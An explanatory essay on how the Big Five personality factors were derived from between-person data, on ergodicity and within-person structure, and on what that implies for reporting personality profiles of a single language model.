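# Applying human trait structure to a single language model: between-person variation, ergodicity and possible substitutes

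## How the Big Five were found and what it means to profile a model

The Big Five are five broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe how people differ in personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (often reversed and called emotional stability) and openness to experience. A Big Five questionnaire asks people to rate how well short statements or adjectives describe them, and the ratings yield a score for each dimension. Psychologists have used these scores to predict job performance, health and divorce. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and published the scores as each model's personality.

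What a model's Big Five scores can mean depends on how the five dimensions were found. Psychologists collected ratings of many people and looked for ratings that rise and fall together from one person to the next, rather than studying one person closely. A language model looks, at least at first, like a single respondent.

### From the dictionary to five dimensions

Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, traces the search that led to the Big Five back to Francis Galton, who in 1884 used a dictionary to estimate how many English words describe character. His approach rests on what psychologists now call the lexical hypothesis, that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with each other end up as single words in some or all languages. If this is right, a dictionary can serve as a rough list of traits.

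In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's dictionary and collected 17,953 words that describe people. They classed 4,504 as stable traits (aggressive, sociable), 4,541 as passing states (scared), 5,226 as social judgements (fascinating), and 3,682 as physical qualities, talents or odd metaphors (Johnson, 2017, *Big-Five Model*).

Raymond Cattell then cut the list to a size he could study. He sorted the words into groups of near-synonyms and added groups from the technical literature, for a total of 171. Acquaintances of 100 adults rated how well each group of words fitted the person they knew. Cattell's team then calculated by hand the correlation between every pair of groups, 14,535 in all. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of ratings move together. Cattell merged strongly correlated groups, using a good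 deal of personal judgement, and reduced the 171 groups to 35. A factor analysis of these (the method is explained below) gave him 12 factors.

Other researchers kept finding five factors. L. L. Thurstone had reported five in 1934, from 1,300 raters who underlined which of 60 adjectives fitted someone they knew well, but he did not pursue the subject. Donald Fiske got five in 1949 from 22 of Cattell's variables. Two US Air Force psychologists, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, settled the number in 1961 by reanalysing eight sets of ratings. Unlike Cattell, who had allowed his factors to overlap, they kept theirs independent of one another, and the same five appeared throughout. The raters ranged from novices to experienced clinicians, and some had known the people they rated for only three days. In *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, Johnson (2023) notes as a weakness that only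 one of the eight samples consisted of women, and that the fifth factor split in two in that sample.

Warren Norman suspected that Cattell's 35 variables had predetermined the five factors, so he went back to the dictionary and sorted a fresh list of trait words into 75 categories. Goldberg later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, scored the ratings by Norman's categories, and found the same five factors. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, report that these five hardly changed when he extracted more factors. Goldberg also named them the Big Five, using "big" to mean that each dimension is broad and covers many narrower traits.

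Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found much the same five traits using questionnaires, starting by reanalyzing one that Cattell had written. Their 240-item inventory of 1992 became a standard instrument.

As John and colleagues read the evidence, the five factors replicate well in Germanic languages and less cleanly in non-Western ones, solutions with only two or three factors are often more robust, and reanalyses in several languages suggest a sixth factor for honesty and humility. The fifth factor has the weakest support. Still, versions of the five appeared across very different raters and word lists, and most classifications in psychology have not been replicated as broadly.

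### Two factors from four items

All of these studies start from a table with one row per person and one column per item. In the invented example below, eight people rate how well four statements fit them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well).

| Person | I am talkative | I am sociable | I worry a lot | I get upset easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
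| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In this table, people who call themselves talkative tend to call themselves sociable too, and those two columns correlate at 0.8. The two worry items also correlate at 0.8. Every correlation between a sociability item and a worry item is exactly zero, so the talkative people include as many worriers as the quiet ones do.

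Factor analysis tries to account for such a grid of correlations with fewer quantities than there are items. For one item the model is

x = λθ + ε

where x is a person's answer, measured from the item's average in units of its standard deviation. θ is the person's position on a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the analyst posits, also scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The factor loading λ is the strength with which the answer depends on θ, and ε is whatever is peculiar to that item, including chance.

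Suppose two items depend on the same θ, with loadings λ₁ and λ₂, and their ε terms are uncorrelated with θ and with each other. The correlation between the items is the average, over people, of (λ₁θ + ε₁)(λ₂θ + ε₂). Every product that contains an ε averages to zero, and θ² averages to 1, so the correlation is λ₁λ₂. Two items that depend on separate, uncorrelated θs correlate at zero.

The table requires two factors because a single θ behind all four items would make the sociability items correlate with the worry items, and they don't. With one θ for each pair and equal loadings within the pair, a correlation of 0.8 means that each item loads about 0.89 on its own factor and zero on the other, which leaves a fifth of its variance to ε.

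Giving the two items equal loadings is an assumption, since loadings of 1.0 and 0.8 would fit just as well. Two items are too few to determine the loadings, but three are enough. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example with six items whose loadings run from 0.9 down to 0.4. The first two items correlate at 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, the square of the first loading. The analyst chooses the factor's name, for example calling it extraversion after seeing that "talkative" and "sociable" go together.

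Suppose now that only person 1 had answered. We could still compute scores of 4.5 for sociability and 4.5 for worry, but not a correlation. Each column would hold one number, which is its own average, so the formula would give zero divided by zero. From person 1 alone we might guess that sociable people worry, but from person 2 alone we might guess the opposite. We learned that the four items fall into two groups from the other rows, so anyone who gives person 1 a score for extraversion is using a grouping found in other people's answers. Psychologists do this routinely, and it works tolerably well for predicting how members of the same population will differ. Whether a pattern found across people also holds within any one of them is a separate question, known as the question of ergodicity.

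### Summary or explanation

Much of the Big Five literature relied on principal components analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the answers, with the weights chosen to keep as much as possible of the spread in the data. It is calculated from the answers, whereas the factor model treats the answers as produced by a latent variable. The two methods can give similar loadings. For the six items with factor loadings from 0.9 to 0.4, a single component gives 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50. The loadings of the weakest items are too high because the weights are chosen to reproduce each item's own variance as well as the variance the items share.

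In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers for running a principal components analysis, getting five components, and describing them as "biologically based psychological tendencies" that cause behaviour. A principal component is a weighted sum of people's answers, so it cannot cause those answers, just as the total on a bill cannot cause the prices. To claim that extraversion makes people answer as they do, a researcher has to set up a latent variable model and test it. The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states beforehand which items load on which factor and then checks the fit. McCrae and colleagues did this in 1996, and the five-factor model fitted badly. They concluded that the test was unsuited to personality data. Borsboom concludes instead that they had misread their components, and his point about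 causes holds even if they were right about the test.

Treating a score as a latent variable therefore makes a stronger claim than treating it as a summary. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that latent variable models are hard to justify unless one takes the variable to exist independently of the answers. They add that the usual model explains differences between people at a single point in time. Such a model also has a testable consequence, called local independence, which is that answers to different items should be unrelated among people with the same θ. The five averages in a language model's profile can always summarize its answers to the questionnaire, but calling them the reason for those answers makes the stronger claim.

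### Norms, and items that count backwards

A raw trait average means little without knowing how other people score. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper against testing AI systems with instruments made for people, cites a reference sample in which the human averages on a five-point scale ranged from 2.89 for the lowest trait to 3.66 for the highest. A score of 3.5 is therefore above average on one trait and below average on another. To account for this, psychologists compare each score with those of a norm group, a large sample from the population the test is meant for. They subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, or they report the percentage of the group that scored lower. A person described as "high in extraversion" has scored higher on that trait than most of the norm group.

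In his 1963 study, Norman asked members of student groups to name the third of their group who best fitted "talkative" and the third who best fitted "silent". The data therefore show only how talkative each person was judged to be compared with the rest of the group.

Most questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. "I tend to be quiet" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the answer from six, so a 5 becomes a 1. These items keep people who agree with everything from scoring high on every trait.

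### The same steps with a language model

To profile a language model, a researcher usually takes a published inventory, puts each item in a prompt and instructs the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5. The researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers and averages the numbers for each trait, and may repeat the procedure several times and average the results. The study then reports five scores, often next to human means. Sühr and colleagues describe a typical finding of such studies, that the model's average scores do not differ significantly from the human ones.

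That finding is very easy to get. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones, so it averages 3 on any trait with equal numbers of both, which is close to typical human scores. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have observed this pattern in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. A mismatch would be inconclusive too, because one could always describe it as a different personality.

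Their larger complaint is that a questionnaire's developers estimate its loadings on people, for instance on English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and no one has shown that these loadings carry over to a language model. Carrying them over requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same θ should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues accept that no one can prove that a language model lacks personality, but one can test whether the factor model behind the questionnaire accounts for the answers of language models as well as it accounts for human answers.

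That test requires loadings estimated from language models' own answers, which takes a table with many rows. One model that has filled in one questionnaire supplies a single row, so its profile uses item groupings, loadings and norms taken from people. To find out from data what would make the profile a true description of this one model, a researcher has to vary something, and there are several options for what to vary.

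A researcher can put the same questions to the model repeatedly and count each run as a row, since models usually pick their words partly at random. The researcher can also reword the items, reorder the answer options or change the instructions around them, and count each version of the prompt as a row. A third option is to write personas, descriptions of characters that the model is asked to answer as, and treat a retired nurse and a young stockbroker as two respondents. The researcher can instead leave the model in its ordinary role and record what it does in many different situations, much as one might follow a single person for several months. Or the rows can be different models, each answering the questionnaire as one person would. Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard.

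## Why structure found across people may not hold within one person

The Big Five come from data with one row per person. Testing whether the same five dimensions describe how one person varies from day to day requires data with one row for each of many days in that person's life. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (the study of single cases), Molenaar (2004) objected that psychologists draw conclusions about variation within a person from differences between people alone. He used theorems from mathematical physics to work out when this is safe, and thought psychological processes very unlikely to meet the conditions. He concluded that psychometrics as practised was incomplete because it lacked "the scientific study of the individual".

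### Time averages and ensemble averages

A spreadsheet could record the minutes that 100 people exercised on each of 100 days, with people in rows and days in columns. The average of a column describes 100 people on a single day, and physicists call it an ensemble average. The average of a row describes one person over 100 days and is called a time average. In an ergodic process, the averages of any row and any column are equal, apart from sampling error, and so are the variances and covariances. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* uses a similar spreadsheet and also gives the example of smoking. If smoking were ergodic, a survey in which 20% of people smoke would imply that everyone smokes for 20% of their life.

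The term "ergodicity" comes from thermodynamics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) credits Molenaar with bringing it into psychology. He stated his conditions for Gaussian processes, in which a person's measurements on any set of occasions jointly follow a normal distribution. Means and covariances, including covariances between days, describe such a process completely, so two processes that share them have the same distribution. Ergodicity is then equivalent to two conditions. The process must be stationary, meaning that no individual's means, variances or covariances change over time. The population must also be homogeneous, meaning that every individual follows the same statistical model with the same parameters.

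von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, write this out for covariances. Let Σᵢₜ be the covariance matrix of person i's answers on occasion t, that is, the grid holding the variance of every item and the covariance of every pair of items. Stationarity requires

Σᵢ₁ = Σᵢ₂ = … = Σᵢₜ for every person i,

up to the last occasion, and homogeneity requires

Σ₁ₜ = Σ₂ₜ = … = Σₙₜ on every occasion t,

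up to the last person. Together they leave one matrix Σ for everybody at all times. The means have to satisfy the same two conditions.

Nobody can test this strict version on people, because estimating Σᵢₜ requires many answers from the same person at the same moment, and a person gives only one. Repeated answers are possible with a language model, which can be restarted from the same prompt as often as needed. Researchers who study people therefore use a weaker version, in which each person's covariance matrix over all occasions has to equal the matrix over all people on each occasion.

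Both conditions fail easily. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine students learning to differentiate in a mathematics class. The students become less frustrated as they improve, so their average frustration is lower in the tenth week than in the first, and the process is not stationary. Hamaker and Schuurman also describe children who reported, task after task, how much effort they made and how much control they felt. Feeling in control led some children to try harder and others to relax. An analysis that pooled the two groups could find no relation between control and later effort, even though the two were related in every child.

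### Fast typists and hurried typing

Typing, an example the methodologist Ellen Hamaker has used, shows how much the two kinds of table can differ. Across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But any one typist makes more errors when hurrying. In the invented numbers below, three typists each copy a page on three occasions, and each entry gives speed in words per minute, then the number of errors.

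| Typist | Unhurried | Usual pace | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34, 7 errors | 40, 8 errors | 46, 9 errors |
| B | 54, 4 errors | 60, 5 errors | 66, 6 errors |
| C | 74, 1 error | 80, 2 errors | 86, 3 errors |

Write xᵢₜ for the speed of typist i on occasion t and yᵢₜ for the errors. Let x̄ᵢ be that typist's own average speed and x̄ the average of everyone. Each speed differs from the overall average by two amounts added together:

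xᵢₜ − x̄ = (x̄ᵢ − x̄) + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)

The first amount is how far the typist's usual speed lies from everyone's, and the second is how far this occasion lies from the typist's usual speed. Errors split in the same way. The total covariance is the average of (xᵢₜ − x̄)(yᵢₜ − ȳ) over all typists and occasions, and multiplying it out gives four products. Two of these multiply a typist's fixed distance from the overall average by that typist's deviations from occasion to occasion. For any one typist the deviations average to zero, so both products vanish. What remains is

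total covariance = covariance of the person means + average within-person covariance

In the table, the typists' average speeds differ from the overall average by −20, 0 and +20, and their average errors by +3, 0 and −3. The products are −60, 0 and −60, so the covariance of the typists' averages is −40. Within each typist, speeds deviate from the typist's own average by −6, 0 and +6, and errors by −1, 0 and +1. The products are 6, 0 and 6, so the covariance within each typist is +4. The total covariance is the sum of the two, −36. The correlation between speed and errors is −1 across the typists' averages, +1 within every typist, and −0.82 across all nine observations.

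A researcher who tests many typists once each estimates the total covariance. Testing each typist on many days and averaging the results shrinks the within-person part roughly in proportion to the number of days, until little is left except the covariance of the person means. Neither method would show the researcher the within-person covariance of +4. Based on the differences between people, typist A should make three fewer errors after speeding up by 20 words a minute, but based on A's own record, A would make about three more.

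The ecological fallacy is applying a group-level result to the individuals in the group. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, notes that people usually trace the idea to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, although the psychologist Edward Thorndike had published on it in 1939. Simpson's paradox is the reversal of a trend when groups are combined, as happens here.

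Nothing in the derivation ties the between-person term to the within-person term. Hunter, Fisher and Geier show this in *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) with simulated examples and analytic results. Von Oertzen and colleagues suggest that opposite signs should be common because two kinds of performance often draw on one limited resource. People with more of the resource do well at both, but each person has to divide what they have, so doing more of one leaves less for the other. For example, they suggest that scientists who publish a lot are also more likely to produce something outstanding, but the time any one of them spends getting results published is time taken from research. Reversals also appear in measured data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) analysed brain imaging and behaviour from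 more than 4,000 people and found that associations between the two reversed when the analysis moved from comparing people to following each person.

### What a trait already rules out

The three typists have the same variance of speed, the same variance of errors and the same covariance of +4 between the two. They differ only in their averages, but that is enough to violate homogeneity. Hamaker and Schuurman give a similar example in which a drink lowers everybody's anxiety by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious in general.

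An extraversion score is meant to capture a lasting difference in how people usually are, so personality is not strictly ergodic. In a strictly ergodic population, everyone would have the same long-run average on "I am talkative", differences in questionnaire answers would reflect only the day on which people filled it in, and no one would have a trait score worth reporting. Since non-ergodicity in this sense is expected, the more useful question is whether the factor structure carries over, meaning that items that vary together across people also vary together, with the same loadings, across one person's days.

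The factor model from the Big Five studies needs only small changes to express this. For item j, answered by person i on occasion t,

xᵢⱼₜ = τⱼ + λⱼθᵢₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

The loading λⱼ means the same as before, and the intercept τⱼ is the typical answer to the item when θ is zero. But θ can now change from day to day. Its value on a given day is a state, and a person's long-run average of θ is their trait level.

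Suppose that τⱼ, λⱼ and the variance of ε are the same for every person on every occasion. Then the covariance between items j and k across people's long-run averages is λⱼλₖ times the variance of trait levels. Across one person's days, it is λⱼλₖ times the variance of that person's states. The two sets of covariances are proportional, so a factor analysis of people would recover the relative loadings that hold within each person from day to day. This is measurement invariance again, with single persons and single days in place of groups. It is a much weaker condition than ergodicity, because people may still differ in their trait level, in how much they fluctuate and in how long a mood lasts. When there are several factors, the correlations between them may also differ from person to person.

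Less will do for some purposes. If loadings match and intercepts do not, one person may call herself helpful more readily than another at the same level of agreeableness. A rise in her ratings then means the same as a rise in his, but a comparison of their levels would mislead. If even the loadings differ, while the same items still belong together, the factors are at best loosely the same. And if the items group differently within a person, the name of the between-person factor has nothing to attach to. (Whether a factor that does fit one person's answers also causes them is a separate question.)

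Part of a structure found across people can hold within one person while the rest does not. Von Oertzen and colleagues designed ergodic subspace analysis for such cases. The method uses the covariance matrix of the person means and the average within-person covariance matrix to find weighted sums of the variables that separate the two sources of variation as sharply as possible. Each sum has an index, which is the share of its variance that lies between people minus the share that lies within them. The index is +1 when all the variance lies between people and −1 when all of it lies within them. Von Oertzen and colleagues propose treating sums with an index from −0.1 to 0.1 as ergodic.

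For the typists, speed minus six times the errors is −8 for A, 30 for B and 68 for C on every occasion. Its index is therefore +1, and one could call it skill. Three times the speed plus twenty times the errors rises from 242 to 280 to 318 as each typist speeds up, with the same values for all three, so its index is −1 and it measures hurry. These two sums account for all the variation in the table, so no part of it is ergodic. Real data are rarely this clear-cut, and the paper holds that some dimensions of cognitive ability appear both between and within people.

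### What repeated measurements show

The classic data for personality come from Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf, who in 1998 published daily self-ratings by 22 students. On 90 successive days, each student rated how well 30 adjectives described them that day, on a seven-point scale. These adjectives yield the Big Five across people. According to von Oertzen and colleagues' summary, that structure did not necessarily hold within a single student over time.

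Three of the 22 students, chosen because their answers showed no obvious trends, illustrate the weaker conditions. When an extraversion factor and an agreeableness factor are fitted to each student's ratings, the best model for every pair of students has equal loadings and unequal intercepts, so their day-to-day changes seem comparable even where their levels are not. This is modest support because the analysis assumes the two factors instead of deriving them from the data. It is also doubtful that the agreeableness items reflect a single dimension for one of the students, and "helpful" hardly loads on the agreeableness factor for any of the three.

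In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) did not fix the number of factors in advance. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, they ran a separate factor analysis on each person's long series of answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and the number of factors varied from person to person. If so, scoring everyone on the same five scales groups some people's answers in a way that does not match their own structure. The exact counts are less reliable, because choosing a number of factors from one person's series is uncertain, and some variation would appear even among people with identical structures.

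Von Oertzen and colleagues also cite two analyses of people observed over 100 days. Positive and negative feelings form two independent dimensions across people but not within one person. In the same participants, cognitive abilities all correlate positively across people, the pattern that led to the idea of general intelligence. But this pattern can break down considerably for specific people over time.

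Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) made the broadest comparison of correlations across people and within people, in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They reanalysed six published data sets in which people had reported their feelings or worn heart monitors on dozens or hundreds of occasions. To get correlations within people, they analysed each person's measurements over time. To get correlations across people, they grouped the same measurements by occasion, so that everyone's first measurements made one cross-section and everyone's second measurements made another. The first sample gave 78 correlations across people, one for each of 78 occasions, and 78 within people, one for each person. The table shows the average correlation of each kind, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets.

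| Sample | Measures | Across people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 people, 43 with an anxiety or depressive disorder | Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| | Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| | Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| 69 people in a sleep study | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 (0.08) | −0.35 (0.22) |
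| 83 people with personality disorders | Positive and negative feelings | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.23) |
| 63 people in a depression trial | Positive and negative feelings | −0.26 (0.07) | −0.33 (0.28) |
| 64 people in a mindfulness trial | Positive and negative feelings | −0.50 (0.09) | −0.58 (0.21) |
| 535 members of the Dutch public | Positive and negative feelings, low arousal | −0.66 (0.07) | −0.46 (0.21) |
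| | Positive and negative feelings, high arousal | −0.43 (0.08) | −0.39 (0.22) |

Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine averages as agreeing, all of them correlations between positive and negative feelings. The gap is large in the first sample, and the covariance decomposition suggests why. A cross-section mixes lasting differences between people with each person's fluctuations on the day. If the mixture correlates at 0.75 and the fluctuations at about 0.47, people's average levels must correlate at more than 0.75. People who are generally low also generally take little pleasure in things, which inflates the apparent link between low mood and loss of pleasure as passing symptoms.

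The best-known finding concerns the bracketed figures. According to the paper's summary, variance is up to four times larger in individuals than in groups. That figure comes from the depression trial, where the standard deviation of the correlations is 0.28 within people and 0.07 across them. Some of this difference is an artefact. With only 30 to 60 reports per person, chance alone would give the individual correlations a standard deviation of about 0.13. The cross-sections all contain the same people, so they share much of their sampling error and look more alike than samples of different people would.

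Even so, much of the variation between people is real. In the first sample, with about 130 reports per person, chance would produce a spread of roughly 0.07 around the average correlation of 0.47, but the observed spread is 0.23. It hardly changes when Fisher and colleagues remove the part of each report predictable from the previous one. For depressed mood and worry, individual correlations range from −0.11 to 0.89. Among the people with personality disorders, positive and negative feelings are unrelated on average, but with a spread of 0.23 around 0.05, the two rise together in some people, while in others one falls as the other rises.

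Another set of ratios in the same paper deserves less weight. The standard deviations of single variables are 3.8 to 13.2 times larger within people than between them. Depressed mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 22 within people and 2.8 between them. But 78 people, more than half of them with a diagnosed disorder, are unlikely to be that similar. Averaging all 78 people on each occasion and measuring how much those averages vary would give a value near 2.8, since 22 divided by the square root of 78 is about 2.5. If the between-person figure was calculated this way, the ratio mostly reflects how many people went into each average.

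Some of this variation matters for treatment. Treatments for phobic avoidance are based on the idea that facing a feared thing reduces the fear. Across people, fear and avoidance correlate positively in every cross-section, but within some people they are unrelated, and a few people appear to approach things more when they are afraid. Fisher and colleagues ask whether people without the positive correlation fail to respond to the treatment. Their data can't answer this, because a correlation between two momentary ratings is weak evidence of causation.

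### How much has to match

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) replied that this is too strict in a letter titled *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They argued that group and individual findings can agree after controlling for whatever makes people differ or change, and they call this conditional equivalence. They see ergodicity as one end of a continuum and think the practical task is to find out which differences need controlling for.

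Testing each person once can still show what happens within individuals if the analysis controls for stable differences between them. Suppose a researcher tests many typists once each and measures their skill separately. Among typists of equal skill, the faster ones that day are the ones in a hurry, and they make more errors. The comparison then correctly describes what happens when one typist speeds up. Adolf and Fried add that a study's design can serve the same purpose as a statistical control. Random assignment in a drug trial balances unmeasured differences between the groups, so the result holds for the average person, provided the effect is stable over time.

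This is logically right, and Fisher and colleagues had described a continuum of cases. The remaining dispute is over how often the necessary controls are available. In the typing case, researchers know beforehand to hold skill constant. Nobody has a list of what to hold constant for the link between worry and low mood, and a researcher can check whether a proposed list is complete only by measuring some people repeatedly. Adolf and Fried concede that whether the conditional conclusions are still meaningful after everything necessary has been held constant depends on the population and the time span. The average response in a trial is also no guide to a particular patient if patients respond differently.

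*Statistics is not measurement* goes much further than Fisher and colleagues, claiming that everything psychologists study is non-ergodic and that variation between individuals is therefore uninformative about variation within them. That conclusion does not follow, because the two can still resemble each other to any degree when the conditions for an exact match fail. For example, von Oertzen and colleagues note that taller people are usually heavier and that a child who grows taller also gets heavier. The sounder criticism is that resemblance needs evidence, which no sample of people measured once can supply. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* objects that personality psychologists use factor analyses of samples, including the five-factor model, to study how individuals function.

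In *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) offer a formal test, the ergodicity information index. They represent structure as a network, with variables as points and the associations between them as lines. The index measures how much information is lost when a single between-person network replaces all the individual ones. Little is lost if people's networks are much the same, but the loss is large if they differ, because the single network then misdescribes many people. In simulations where it was known whether the data were ergodic, the index distinguished ergodic from non-ergodic data.

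Individual networks estimated from limited data will differ somewhat even when the people are alike, so the index needs a baseline for comparison. Golino and colleagues supply one with a bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many artificial data sets to show how much it varies by chance. They use the result to judge whether an ergodic process is likely to have produced the data. Their sense of "ergodic" is looser than Molenaar's, because the index concerns whether a structure holds for individuals. This is a weaker question, and the one that a psychologist interested in traits has reason to ask.

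Golino and colleagues applied the test to two sets of intensive repeated measurements, one on personality and one from neuroscience, and both failed. They then grouped participants with similar networks into clusters and tested each cluster. Some passed, meaning that one structure could represent everyone in the cluster without significant loss. In the neuroscience data, two clusters matched the division between young and older adults. For personality, the results suggest a middle position between five dimensions for everyone and a separate psychology for each person. However, the clusters were formed and tested on the same data, so they still need to be checked with new participants.

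## What a trait score can mean for one person

Suppose Ann scores one standard deviation above the average for extraversion on a personality questionnaire. A psychologist who says she is high in extraversion could mean that she is more extraverted than most people, that she behaves in an extraverted way for much of an ordinary week, or that a trait inside her makes her behave that way. These are the comparative, distributional and causal readings. People easily move from one to another, but a questionnaire that many people answer once gives direct support only to the comparative reading.

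### Ann among other people

On the comparative reading, Ann's score gives only her place in a population. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, compares scores on a latent variable with IQ scores. Test makers scale IQ to have a population mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 115 means only that the person is one standard deviation above the mean. Nobody could check whether 115 is correct by scanning the person's brain or timing their nerve fibres, because the score depends on how everyone else did. In the same way, if extraversion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, "Ann's score is 1" is true when 84% of the population score lower than her.

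An IQ score at least starts from a count of correct answers, which doesn't depend on how other people did. A latent variable has no such starting count, and the model determines only the differences between people, or often only their order.

The comparative reading is hard to refute because it is only a claim about how one person compares with others. An employer choosing between applicants needs to know only how they differ, and so does a researcher studying whether extraverts live longer. Even if Ann's answers vary together from day to day in a pattern unrelated to the Big Five, she still scored higher than 84% of people.

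Interpreting a trait score assumes a definite population, since someone who stands out in the general population may be unremarkable among actors. It also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for everyone in that population. Using the score to forecast further assumes that people's rank order stays much the same over time, which takes at least two rounds of testing to check.

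### Ann's ordinary week

The distributional reading is about Ann's own behaviour. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), the psychologist William Fleeson proposed describing a trait by the whole distribution of a person's states, meaning how often the person acts at each level of the trait. He ran three experience-sampling studies, each lasting two to three weeks, in which participants repeatedly reported how they were behaving as they went about their lives. The reports covered states that correspond to the Big Five, such as how extraverted someone was acting at the time.

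The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. Yet the centre of each person's distribution of states was almost perfectly stable, as were differences between people in the spread and shape of their distributions. How much a person's extraversion varied also reflected how strongly they reacted to situations that call for it.

Suppose Ann's extraversion averages 5 on a seven-point scale and her neighbour Ben's averages 4. Both vary around their averages in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3. If we pick a random moment from each of their weeks, Ben is more extraverted than Ann about 29% of the time. Ann is still the more extraverted person because her average is higher.

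Wide variation and stable averages sound contradictory, but averaging reconciles them. Suppose that half of the variance in momentary extraversion lies between people and half within them. Single reports from two unrelated moments then correlate at only 0.5 across people. If we average 40 reports for each person, the between-person half stays as it is and the within-person half shrinks by a factor of 40. Two separate averages of 40 reports therefore correlate at

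0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/40) ≈ 0.98

Even if 80% of the variance lay within people, the averages would correlate at 0.91. Real correlations would be somewhat lower, because moods last for hours and so reports are not independent. Stable averages are therefore weak evidence that people are consistent from one moment to the next, and Ann's average is a poor guide to what she will do at four o'clock this afternoon.

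This reading is attractive because it lets people be inconsistent and still have a personality. Part of it also holds without a population. If everyone but Ann disappeared, her states would still average 5 out of 7, though "high" would then have to mean high on the scale.

Treating Ann's average as her level of extraversion assumes that the sampled moments are typical of her life and that she reports them accurately. Adjective ratings may overstate how much her behaviour changes, since they also cover thoughts and feelings that an observer would not see. Less obviously, the average also assumes that the extraversion items rise and fall together within Ann. If her talkativeness and energy vary independently, their average doesn't measure her level of any one thing.

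In an early single-case study in 1950, Raymond Cattell and a colleague tracked a patient with a peptic ulcer on 49 measures over 54 days. According to Revelle and Wilt's summary in *The Dynamics of Personality*, some of the factors in this patient matched factors found across people and some did not.

Revelle and Wilt also object to describing a person by an average. They write that a song is not the average note played, and they think personality lies in how feelings, thoughts, goals and actions follow one another. Their evidence includes a study of how positive and negative feelings correlate within each person. As in Fisher and colleagues' data, the correlation differed from person to person, and each person's value was stable over several weeks. Separate distributions of positive and negative feelings would not show this correlation, because it depends on how the two vary together. This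 is a sound objection to treating averages as the whole personality, but not to the weaker claim that Ann's extraversion centres on a high value.

A distribution of states also doesn't explain why a person has those states. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore divides a trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution of states. The explanatory part consists of the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce the states, such as how a person interprets a situation and what they want from it. Fleeson and Jayawickreme treat the parts as separate entities that together make up the whole trait, and they ask psychologists to identify the mechanisms. So the theory aims to explain the Big Five without assuming that a single thing called extraversion produces extraverted states in everybody.

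### Extraversion as a cause

The causal reading goes further. Borsboom cites Robert McCrae and Paul Costa for the view that extraversion causes people to go to parties. This view has merit, because a common cause would explain why talkativeness, sociability and party-going tend to go together across large numbers of people. If the cause lasted for years, it would also explain why people's averages are so stable. But other explanations are possible, since people who dislike company have little reason to like parties, whether or not a single trait causes both.

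Borsboom and colleagues argue that differences in extraversion between people can cause differences in their answers, because the relation meets John Stuart Mill's three criteria for a cause. Groups that differ in extraversion differ in their expected answers, the difference in extraversion comes first, and groups with equal extraversion have equal expected answers. But Borsboom and colleagues reject the claim that Ann's own level of extraversion causes her answers, because a cause has to vary together with its effect, and in the standard model Ann's level is a constant.

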